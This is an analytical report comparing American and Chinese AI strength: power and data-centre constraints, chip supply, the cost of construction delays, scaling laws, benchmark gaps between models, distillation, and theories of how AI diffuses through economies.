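Some of the requests in this queue are speculative or duplicates, and industry insiders report that developers drop two thirds of them when the grid operator asks for money. Grids are also full for only a few hours a year. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could connect 110 gigawatts of new data centres if these cut their demand 1 per cent of the time. All American data centres now total 29.2 gigawatts, according to KrASIA's *The AI space race*. So a good part of the shortage comes from peak hours and connection rules, and governments could ease it without building many power stations.

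Developers who can't wait for a grid connection burn gas on site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that reaching first operation in the United States takes 18 months with on-site gas and 30 months with a grid connection. OpenAI's Abilene site got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. But on-site power costs more and is hard to run reliably at gigawatt scale, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest turbine makers, is sold out through 2028.

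### Cooling, networks and software

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. Modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so an ordinary data centre would need far more cooling equipment, and often a bigger power supply, to replace its old machines with AI chips.

The chips then have to work together. Developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow link leaves fast chips idle. A good network can partly make up for weak chips. In *The Geopolitics of AI Infrastructure* (2025), Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, described how Huawei does this with its CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 of its Ascend chips through optical links and uses a lot of electricity. A contributor to the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*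 judged the system about half as cost-efficient as the ones American companies can buy.

Poor software can keep developers from making full use of good chips. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and Blablová and Rahman describe the Chinese equivalents as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. They expect Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them, and to accept higher costs when they can't. In Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, Zhipu AI is the only notable laboratory whose own documents record training on Huawei chips. This is weak evidence that few laboratories do so, since at least 40 per cent of top models come with no indication of the hardware used, and the press has widely reported that DeepSeek also trains on Huawei chips.

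Even a finished data centre does not use all its chips all the time. Phillips-Robins et al. assume that a centre sells 70 per cent of its chip hours, with nearly full use during training and less once the chips switch to inference. No good national figures exist. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index* (2026) found in June that developers had deployed almost 5 per cent of the Grace-Blackwell chips it tracks (the family that includes the GB200), or little more than 100,000. But the Abilene site alone was running an estimated 100,000 GB200s six months earlier. The 5 per cent figure is probably low mainly because companies disclose few clusters and announce many early, rather than because many chips are idle.

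### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out which of these obstacles matter most to investors. They estimated the costs and revenues of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre full of GB200 chips over twelve years in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Britain and the United States. The American site was worth roughly $10 billion after they discounted future cash flows by about 6 per cent a year. They then changed one assumption at a time.

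| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan | $172 million |

They conclude that speed matters more than anything else a government can influence, and that a company should be willing to pay double for electricity to open a year sooner. A year's delay costs $543 million in their model, even though a full centre earns nearly $200 million a month at first, because the bill for the chips also moves back a year. At a discount rate of 6 per cent, postponing every payment by a year cuts a project's value by 5.7 per cent, which is about the loss they report. Nearly all the cost of delay in the model therefore seems to be interest.

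Whether delay or electricity prices matter more also depends on the size of each change. A year's delay costs more than doubled electricity prices, but six months' delay costs less. Industrial electricity in Britain costs about three times as much as in the United States, and a British project takes about ten months longer. On the figures in the table, the price difference would cost an investor about $880 million and the delay less than $543 million, so electricity prices look like the bigger handicap for Britain.

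The researchers estimate that it takes about 22 months to get from approval to the first running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. The American figure assumes a welcoming state such as Texas. With one more year of delay, the United States would fall from second to fifth among the ten countries.

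The researchers acknowledge that these estimates are rough. The American projects they examined took 13 months on average with on-site power and 25 with a grid connection, and they raised both numbers out of caution. Their figure for a grid-connected site in India relies heavily on two projects by one company. They assume that a data centre earns the same in every country, although renting a chip in South Korea costs 23 per cent more than in most of the others. The timelines also leave out site selection and early planning, which is often when local opponents try to stop a project.

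The model measures an investor's loss, and a state in a race may lose much more. Because the world's compute is growing so fast, a data centre that opens a year late with the same chips adds much less to its country's share. Its owner could recover some of the loss by fitting newer chips.

### Chinese power and American chips

China, which is not among the ten countries, clearly has a different problem. It generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors think it has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make.

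China's Inner Mongolia region nearly quadrupled its computing capacity in under two years, according to People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). One of the largest sites there is Huawei's campus at Horinger, which Ben Cottier and Lynette Bye studied from satellite images in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). They identified and measured the rooftop cooling units to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and took that as the limit on the power the computers could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI servers, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Several signs, including the coloured traces that moving fans leave in satellite images, suggested that three of the four were running.

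Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips inside the campus, so Cottier and Bye inferred the number from estimates of Huawei's sales. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000. The table compares the campus with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The figures come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*, and the last two rows are ratios of those figures.

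| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | about $79,000 | about $32,000 |

Horinger has 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2 but uses 18 per cent as much power. At that rate, China needs about two and a half times as much electricity as the United States for the same computing, and it can supply that much. If all the compute China had at the end of 2025 were as inefficient as Horinger, it would need about five gigawatts, the output of five typical nuclear power stations.

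Chips are harder to find. Epoch AI assumes that 76 per cent of the racks at Horinger are in use, the rate reported for the district, which is consistent with China having more data-centre space than chips to fill it. Huawei's worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But by 2028 Nvidia should also get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, so Huawei's total output would still be a tiny fraction of Nvidia's.

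Huawei's customers are planning large sites anyway. DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that each chip equals about half an H100, so the order would add roughly as much compute as Horinger has now. Huawei couldn't fill a one-gigawatt site from stock, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, so the order will test its production capacity.

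Imports could ease China's chip shortage much faster than domestic production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that importing three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

The United States has the chips but is short of powered sites to run them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called energy the biggest bottleneck to American leadership in AI. According to an opinion piece from CEPA, a Washington think tank, a country that cannot deliver power by the gigawatt will see its lead erode however many chips it has. So far, the shortage has not stopped the biggest projects. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The Colossus 2 data centre got power quickly from gas turbines installed just across the state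 line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there.

Local opposition may be harder to overcome than grid constraints. Residents worry about electricity bills, pollution and jobs, and their lawsuits can delay a project for years. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues don't expect it to pass but call the opposition "a genuine political groundswell". The Chinese state can override such objections, and satellite images show that it demolished villages at Horinger to make room. Even so, the first building there took 20 months from land clearing to operation, only slightly faster than the American estimate.

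For now, China's bottleneck is tighter. American developers can get around grid limits by paying more for gas, while Chinese developers have no good substitute for advanced memory. This could reverse. The contributor who judged CloudMatrix half as cost-efficient also thinks China could overtake the United States after 2030 if it masters the most advanced chipmaking machines just as American power shortages become a serious constraint.

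### Taiwan, minerals and drones

Both countries could also lose access to new chips. Epoch AI traced semiconductors through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The estimate covers the whole economy, so Chinese AI wouldn't necessarily suffer 2.7 times as much as American AI. China is presumably more exposed because it makes so many of the world's electronic goods.

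For AI chips, the United States may depend on Taiwan more than China does. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* notes that Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers, and argues that new factories in Arizona are unlikely to be ready in time to make much difference. Chinese regulators, meanwhile, are considering barring companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign chip factories. A war over Taiwan would therefore cut off most new American AI chips but leave the existing ones running. Huawei makes so few chips that China would need many years to close the gap, even if it could keep producing them during the war. Bloomberg Economics, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or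 9.6 per cent of world GDP.

China also has some leverage. It supplies more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use and has about 90 per cent of the rare earths they need, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Many parts for American transformers also come from China, so Beijing could slow the supply of power as well as chips. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), self-sufficiency is unrealistic for the United States, but stockpiles and alternative suppliers could greatly reduce China's leverage.

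Data centres are also targets in war. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf with drones, and it has threatened OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi. Data centres are easy to find because their cooling towers are visible in satellite images, and a single site can hold a lot of a country's compute. Many commercial insurance policies exclude war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured.

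They also modelled the effect of the war. In peacetime a data centre in the UAE is worth about 3.5 per cent more than the same one in the United States. A short war, with a six-month delay and more expensive shipping and insurance, would leave it worth 1.7 per cent less, and a long one 7.8 per cent less. These are guesses about one kind of investor, and a government that wanted compute for its own purposes might accept the loss. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's main shipping route, could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably wouldn't derail the worldwide build-out.

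## Turning compute into better AI models

Once its chips are running, a developer can use them for a bigger training run, for experiments, or to let a finished model work longer on each question. All three improve results, but each further gain takes several times as much compute as the last, and rivals learn a lot from one another. The United States therefore leads by much less in models than in chips.

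### How compute improves a model

Extra compute lets developers train a larger model, train on more text, or both. IAPS reports that for more than a decade, and across several orders of magnitude of compute, models trained with more of it have done better on tests of reasoning.

Experiments use a lot of compute because developers can seldom tell in advance which ideas will work. To test a new training method, they train models with and without it, often at several sizes, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a big one. Heim writes in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that American companies have spent only a fraction of their compute on training the frontier models themselves.

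In September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, developers began to use much more compute to answer questions. These models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so a hard question can take many times as much compute as a simple one. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way. Some of that difference must come from new training methods, because developers also train these models to reason well.

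### Why each gain costs more

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) measured the returns to compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls roughly as a small power of the compute used to train it:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error by about 11 per cent, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. The next 11 per cent cut takes another tenfold increase, to a hundred times the original amount. The exponent depends on how a model is trained, and a small fall in error can make a model much more useful, so the formula can't predict how much better a model will get at programming, for example. But in practice, steady progress has needed steep increases in compute. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't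 use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), while the top score on the index rose in a straight line.

Larger training runs may also bring smaller gains as good text runs out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a projection that developers will exhaust the supply of human-written text between 2026 and 2032, and finds no firm evidence that AI-written text can fully replace it in the first, largest stage of training.

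### What a lead in compute is worth in time

Better algorithms let a developer get the same result from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

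The estimate ends in 2023, but some later models fit it. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates and gives training compute in trillions of trillions of calculations.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (United States) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | December 2024 | 3.4 | 137 |
| Grok 4 (United States) | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (United States) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
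| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute 21 months later, or 2.8 times less per year. It was also the better model (its score is for an update from March 2025), so the compute needed to match GPT-4's performance fell faster than that. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative because their developers don't publish them.

The formula that converts a lead in chips into months of growth also works for algorithms if the follower's yearly gain from better algorithms replaces the growth rate. If both sides know the same algorithms, the formula gives the time the follower needs to match the leader's present results.

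| Yearly gain of the follower | 10 to 1 lead | 7 to 1 lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (slow algorithmic progress) | 47 months | 39 months |
| 2.8 times (central estimate) | 27 months | 22 months |
| 5.3 times (fast algorithmic progress) | 17 months | 14 months |
| 7.1 times (central estimate, and compute growing 2.5 times a year) | 14 months | 12 months |

A tenfold lead in compute thus puts a state a little over two years ahead of a rival whose stock of chips isn't growing. If the rival's compute also grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent pace for the world, the two gains multiply and the gap shrinks to 14 months. China's 7 to 1 disadvantage would put it about a year behind if it copied nothing. The gap would be longer if China's compute grew more slowly, as it might because Huawei makes so few chips.

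### How far behind China is

Epoch AI calculates that since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In spring 2026 CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In June the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged about as capable overall as the six-month-old GPT-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

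By other measures, the gap looks almost closed. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were 6 per cent behind in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent on Stanford's index. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a figure of about 3 per cent in October.

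The strongest case for parity is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up.

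K3 may well match the best American models at building websites but be many months behind them at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached on average step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's code, K3 never gained the ability to run any program it chose on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 tasks on average.

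Estimates of how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones are also less exact than they look, because capability improves in jumps as new models come out. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a Chinese model usually falls between two American ones in capability, so the lag depends on which of the two you compare it with. Fitting a smooth line to each country's models avoids this choice, but the estimated lag then depends on the line you fit.

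On any of these measures, the gap in models is small compared with the gaps in resources. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China. According to the 2025 edition of Stanford's index, private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, a ratio of nearly 12 to 1. The American figure rose to $285.9 billion in 2025. Private investment leaves out government money, which matters more in China, so the 12 to 1 ratio overstates the difference in total spending.

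### What easy tests hide

A 3 per cent gap can coexist with an eight-month gap because many tests are now too easy to separate good models from better ones. The table shows the percentage scores from CAISI's July assessment.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (SMT 2025) | 98 | 96 | 99 | 95 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91 | 90 | 96 | 93 |
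| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75 | 74 | 81 | 90 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 39 | 32 | 71 | 66 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 42 | 44 | 78 | 80 |

The two Chinese models match the American ones on competition maths, where all of them score near 100 per cent, but score about half as high on PortBench, the only one of the five tests that CAISI has kept private. Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall answers instead of working them out.

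CAISI's method for combining tests shows how much a ceiling can hide. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A fixed difference in ability then multiplies the odds of success by a fixed amount, whatever the task. In the spring evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so its odds of success were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek solves 50 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 per cent of the time. On one that DeepSeek solves 97 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99.8 per cent of the time. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 43 percentage points on the harder task and less than 3 on the easier one.

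On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI, a US government body, fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, which makes it less likely that it chose tests to favour American companies. It gives five subject areas equal weight, which is a judgement about what matters. Someone who only wants a model to build websites would care more about Arena's coding ranking.

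### How followers catch up

Developers who read research papers learn which methods worked, so they don't need the compute that others used to find out. Chinese researchers also wrote 41 of the hundred most cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, according to Stanford HAI.

Developers give away more by releasing open-weight models than by publishing papers, because anyone can download the models, run them and train them further. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, other companies got a free model about as good as the best of late 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. A country that has never trained a large model can therefore have one from a few months behind the frontier, if it has the chips to run it. Chinese companies now supply many of these models, and investigators for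 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found them already in wide use across the American economy.

Distillation transfers some of a closed model's abilities to another model. A developer sends the closed model many questions, collects its answers and, where possible, its written reasoning, then trains the other model to produce the same output. Companies normally use this technique on their own large models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American developers forbid others from using it on their models to build competitors.

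In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on a huge scale. The agencies describe millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, sent through resellers and shared subscriptions that hid who was sending them. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". Anthropic had earlier counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare.

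Public evidence doesn't show how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure its contribution to Chinese AI as a whole. The agencies cite billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while leading models train on tens of trillions, so distilled text can't have replaced ordinary training. But a small amount of well-chosen text can matter a great deal in the later stages, when a developer teaches a model to reason or use tools.

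The history of the lag is weak evidence against the strongest version of the charge. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, but the lag in 2026 was still about as long as the average since 2023. Either distillation helped less than the agencies think, or it made up for something that would otherwise have lengthened the lag, such as export controls. A better test would be whether Chinese models fall further behind as American companies get better at blocking distillation requests. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects them to, and wrote in a memo quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that such models rest on "fragile foundations". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weakness at hacking may be an early sign of this. Public versions of American models have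 safeguards against hacking requests, which would leave a distiller with little to copy. Moonshot may also just have put less effort into training K3 for hacking.

Skilled people take their methods with them when they change jobs or countries. Stanford finds that the United States still has more AI researchers than any other country, but that the number moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. If that continues, more of the people who know how to train a frontier model will work elsewhere.

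A shortage of compute has also pushed Chinese developers towards cheaper methods. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of CAISI's seven comparisons. But cheaper methods help a follower only until the leaders adopt them, and IAPS argues that the leaders then use the savings to train larger models. DeepSeek publishes much of what it learns, so companies with many more chips can make the same savings.

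### What keeps the leaders ahead

A company with more chips can test more ideas, and it doesn't have to publish the ones that work. In 2025, developers released 80 of 95 notable models without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their leading models. Competitors then have to rediscover the methods or infer them from the models' answers. More compute also lets a company offer long reasoning to many customers at once, while a company with less compute has to ration it or charge more.

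Followers can only distil a model they have access to, and the best American models exist for months before the public can use them. A forum comment headed *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* gives Anthropic's Mythos as an example. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, looked less than two months behind the best public American model. But Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, which the commenter thinks put the real gap at about six months. If Chinese companies release their models soon after finishing them, comparisons of public models will regularly understate the American lead. A company can also use an unreleased model to help build the next one while rivals are still studying its previous model.

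### Why more chips don't guarantee a better model

Many of the chips that make up the American lead are not used by frontier AI laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran smaller developers' models, other companies' services and systems such as those that choose advertisements. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the total, but they probably gave their frontier laboratories only about half of their compute.

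OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, while all of China had nearly 1.9 million, including smuggled chips. China could therefore equip a project on OpenAI's scale only by giving it nearly all of those chips. In practice, several Chinese companies share the chips, and the best of them are still only months behind. Either they concentrate their chips well, or what they learn from others makes up for much of the difference in compute.

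Some of the American companies with the most compute have done worse than their chips would suggest. By the figures in the table above, xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, and was offering researchers enormous pay packages, but in May 2026 it was still trying to catch up. Anthropic became one of the leading developers with less compute than OpenAI. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's compute at 1.4 gigawatts and OpenAI's at 1.9, and Anthropic reportedly spent little more than 40 per cent as much as OpenAI on rented computing in 2025.

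These cases don't show that chips are unimportant, because all of these companies have far more of them than a university or a small country does. They show only that a two- or threefold difference, and sometimes a larger one, matters less than how well a company uses the chips it has. Anthropic also spent heavily on compute once its models sold, agreeing in 2026 to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of one large data centre, Colossus 1, and part of another.

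This trade also makes it harder to tell cause from effect in the data. Companies with good models earn more and buy more chips, so compute and quality would rise together even if compute contributed little. The leaders are likely to keep buying. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with a fifth of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the total, they would hold about 80 per cent of it within five years. A country's stock of chips would then be a much better guide to the compute behind its best models than it is now.

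## Spreading AI through the economy

A good model adds to a country's strength once companies, hospitals and government offices use it to get more done. Lennart Heim thinks the main limit on such use is the supply of chips for running models, while Jeffrey Ding thinks it is the supply of engineers who can adapt a new technology to ordinary businesses.

### Heim's AI workers

In the RAND commentary, Heim compares AI systems to "virtual employees" who do mental work. Each one needs computing power while it works, so the number an economy can employ depends on its compute. Heim estimated American capacity at about ten times China's and concluded that the United States could employ about ten times as many AI workers, even if Chinese models were equally good. The commentary's chart, however, shows 77 per cent for the United States and 12 per cent for China, which implies a ratio of a little over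 six to one. Heim expects the lead to compound because AI workers also do research, and because a company with more customers can spread the cost of building a model over more sales and reinvest the proceeds.

How much this matters depends on how much compute one AI worker needs. At the end of 2025 the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents, with perhaps 16 million in the United States and 1.9 million in China. The table assumes that half of each stock runs finished models, that an AI worker does as much work as a human worker, and that about 165 million people work in the United States and 730 million in China.

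| H100-equivalents per AI worker | AI workers in the US | Addition to the US workforce | AI workers in China | Addition to the Chinese workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 million | 5% | 0.95 million | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 80 million | 48% | 9.5 million | 1.3% |
| 0.01 | 800 million | 485% | 95 million | 13% |

The American lead is about eight to one in every row. If an AI worker needs a whole H100, that lead is equivalent to 5 per cent more labour, which is useful but would hardly change the balance between two great powers. If it needs a hundredth of one, China's shortage of chips would be a severe handicap, provided that the American economy could usefully employ 800 million extra workers, which may be harder than supplying them with chips.

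Heim's argument also treats a country's compute as if only that country used it. But a bank in Singapore can rent AI workers that run in Virginia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites a Microsoft study that ranked countries by the share of people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were near the top, while the United States, which has most of the world's AI chips, came twenty-fourth. If a country can buy AI services freely, its own stock of chips matters less than Heim suggests. The argument fits China better, because American developers don't sell their models there and the US government restricts chip exports to China.

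### Ding's theory of diffusion

Ding studies general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in most sectors, and deliver their full benefits only in combination with other inventions. Ding argues that a country rises by diffusion, which means getting such a technology into as many industries as possible. Many other scholars have held that it rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries, or "leading sectors". On Ding's view, the scarce ingredient is a broad base of competent engineers, and the schools and technical associations that produce them.

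Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which sets out the theory, rests mainly on three historical cases. A review roundtable in *Asia Policy* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises and criticises them.

Ding attributes Britain's lead in the first industrial revolution to the spread of machinery through many trades, whereas older accounts credit textiles and steam engines. Associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, while mechanics' institutes taught evening classes.

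By the late nineteenth century Germany had the leading chemical industry, but the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain in productivity. American manufacturers had adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts (parts made precisely enough to be swapped for one another) across a wide range of industries. According to ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race*, American colleges also trained more chemical engineers than Germany did, and those engineers then applied European discoveries in one industry after another.

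Japan did not overtake the United States, although it dominated consumer electronics and other new industries in the 1980s and many people expected it to. Computers spread further and faster through the American economy, especially in services, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. Two reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, find this case especially persuasive because the leading-sector theory wrongly predicted a change of leadership.

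Ding also tested part of the theory statistically on a much larger group of countries, and found that those with broader training in software engineering used computers more. This supports the link from skills to diffusion, but the evidence for a link from diffusion to national power still comes from a few historical cases.

Ding's list of publications, *Research*, summarizes a 2023 article that applies the same reasoning to the early postwar Soviet Union and to China. A country that looks strong when one counts its inventions can look weak when one considers how widely it uses them. Based on how widely China used inventions, Ding judged it to be far from a scientific and technological superpower.

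The theory is narrower than its title suggests. In a podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said it explains how technology helped Britain become the economic leader but does not fully explain why Britain was a great power. Even if Ding is right about AI, a state with a more productive economy would still have to turn its wealth into influence over rivals.

### What the reviewers object to

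Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics, argues that Ding's theory is of little use in advance because nobody can be sure which technologies are general-purpose until they have spread. Ding replies that researchers can make an early guess, for example by counting how many fields of patents mention a technology. Drezner also objects that if diffusion takes decades, a change of leadership begins long before any politician has a reason to act. He adds that the book contains little about those who lose from a new technology and try to stop it.

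Wei and Solingen want to know how to identify the right schools and institutions before a technology spreads. Ding concedes that the book doesn't specify this, since the institutions have ranged from evening lectures to computer science degrees. The risk is circular reasoning, where a country's institutions are judged good because the technology spread there.

They also ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it can replace workers and might drive its own spread. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent may be able to rewrite a company's old software, connect its databases and train its staff. If so, AI would supply much of the engineering skill that Ding thinks is scarce, and a country would need chips to get more of that skill. Compute, which Heim sees as a bottleneck, would then matter more relative to the supply of skilled people.

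David Kang argues more simply that Japan failed because it had far fewer people than the United States. He adds that Japan avoided economic reform and grew by only about 1 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019. China has four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of American income per head to match the American economy. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came closer to the United States than China has. Japan's income per head peaked at about 85 per cent of the American level and its GDP at 71 per cent, while China's GDP is now about 65 per cent of America's.

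The two Japanese figures must use different prices, because a country with half the population of the United States and 85 per cent of its income per head would have 43 per cent of its GDP, not 71. At market exchange rates, Ding's reply is still sound. Adjusted for local prices, however, China's economy is already larger than America's, which makes Kang's point about population much harder to dismiss. Kang also notes that, according to a figure in Ding's own book, rising efficiency accounted for 78 per cent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007. That would be unlikely in a country that was bad at absorbing technology.

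### Why productivity lags behind use

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The gains appeared about ten years later. Electricity took longer to raise productivity. Many factory owners at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else alone. The big savings came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which required new buildings and different working habits.

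Companies adopting AI need to spend money on cleaning up data, retraining staff and changing who checks which work. These costs come before the benefits, so measured productivity can stall or fall while companies reorganise. Some companies delay adopting AI because whatever they install now may be out of date in a year.

Tasks that AI does not do set a further limit. Suppose AI can take over a share *s* of the time a job needs and do that part *k* times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

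1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

Extra compute speeds up work only a little while AI can do just part of most jobs, but a great deal once it can do nearly all of each one. If AI does 40 per cent of a job ten times faster, the whole job goes 1.56 times faster. Doing that part a hundred times faster raises the overall speed-up only to 1.66, because people still have to do the other 60 per cent. If AI can do 95 per cent of the job, the same tenfold increase in AI speed raises the overall speed-up from 6.9 to 16.8.

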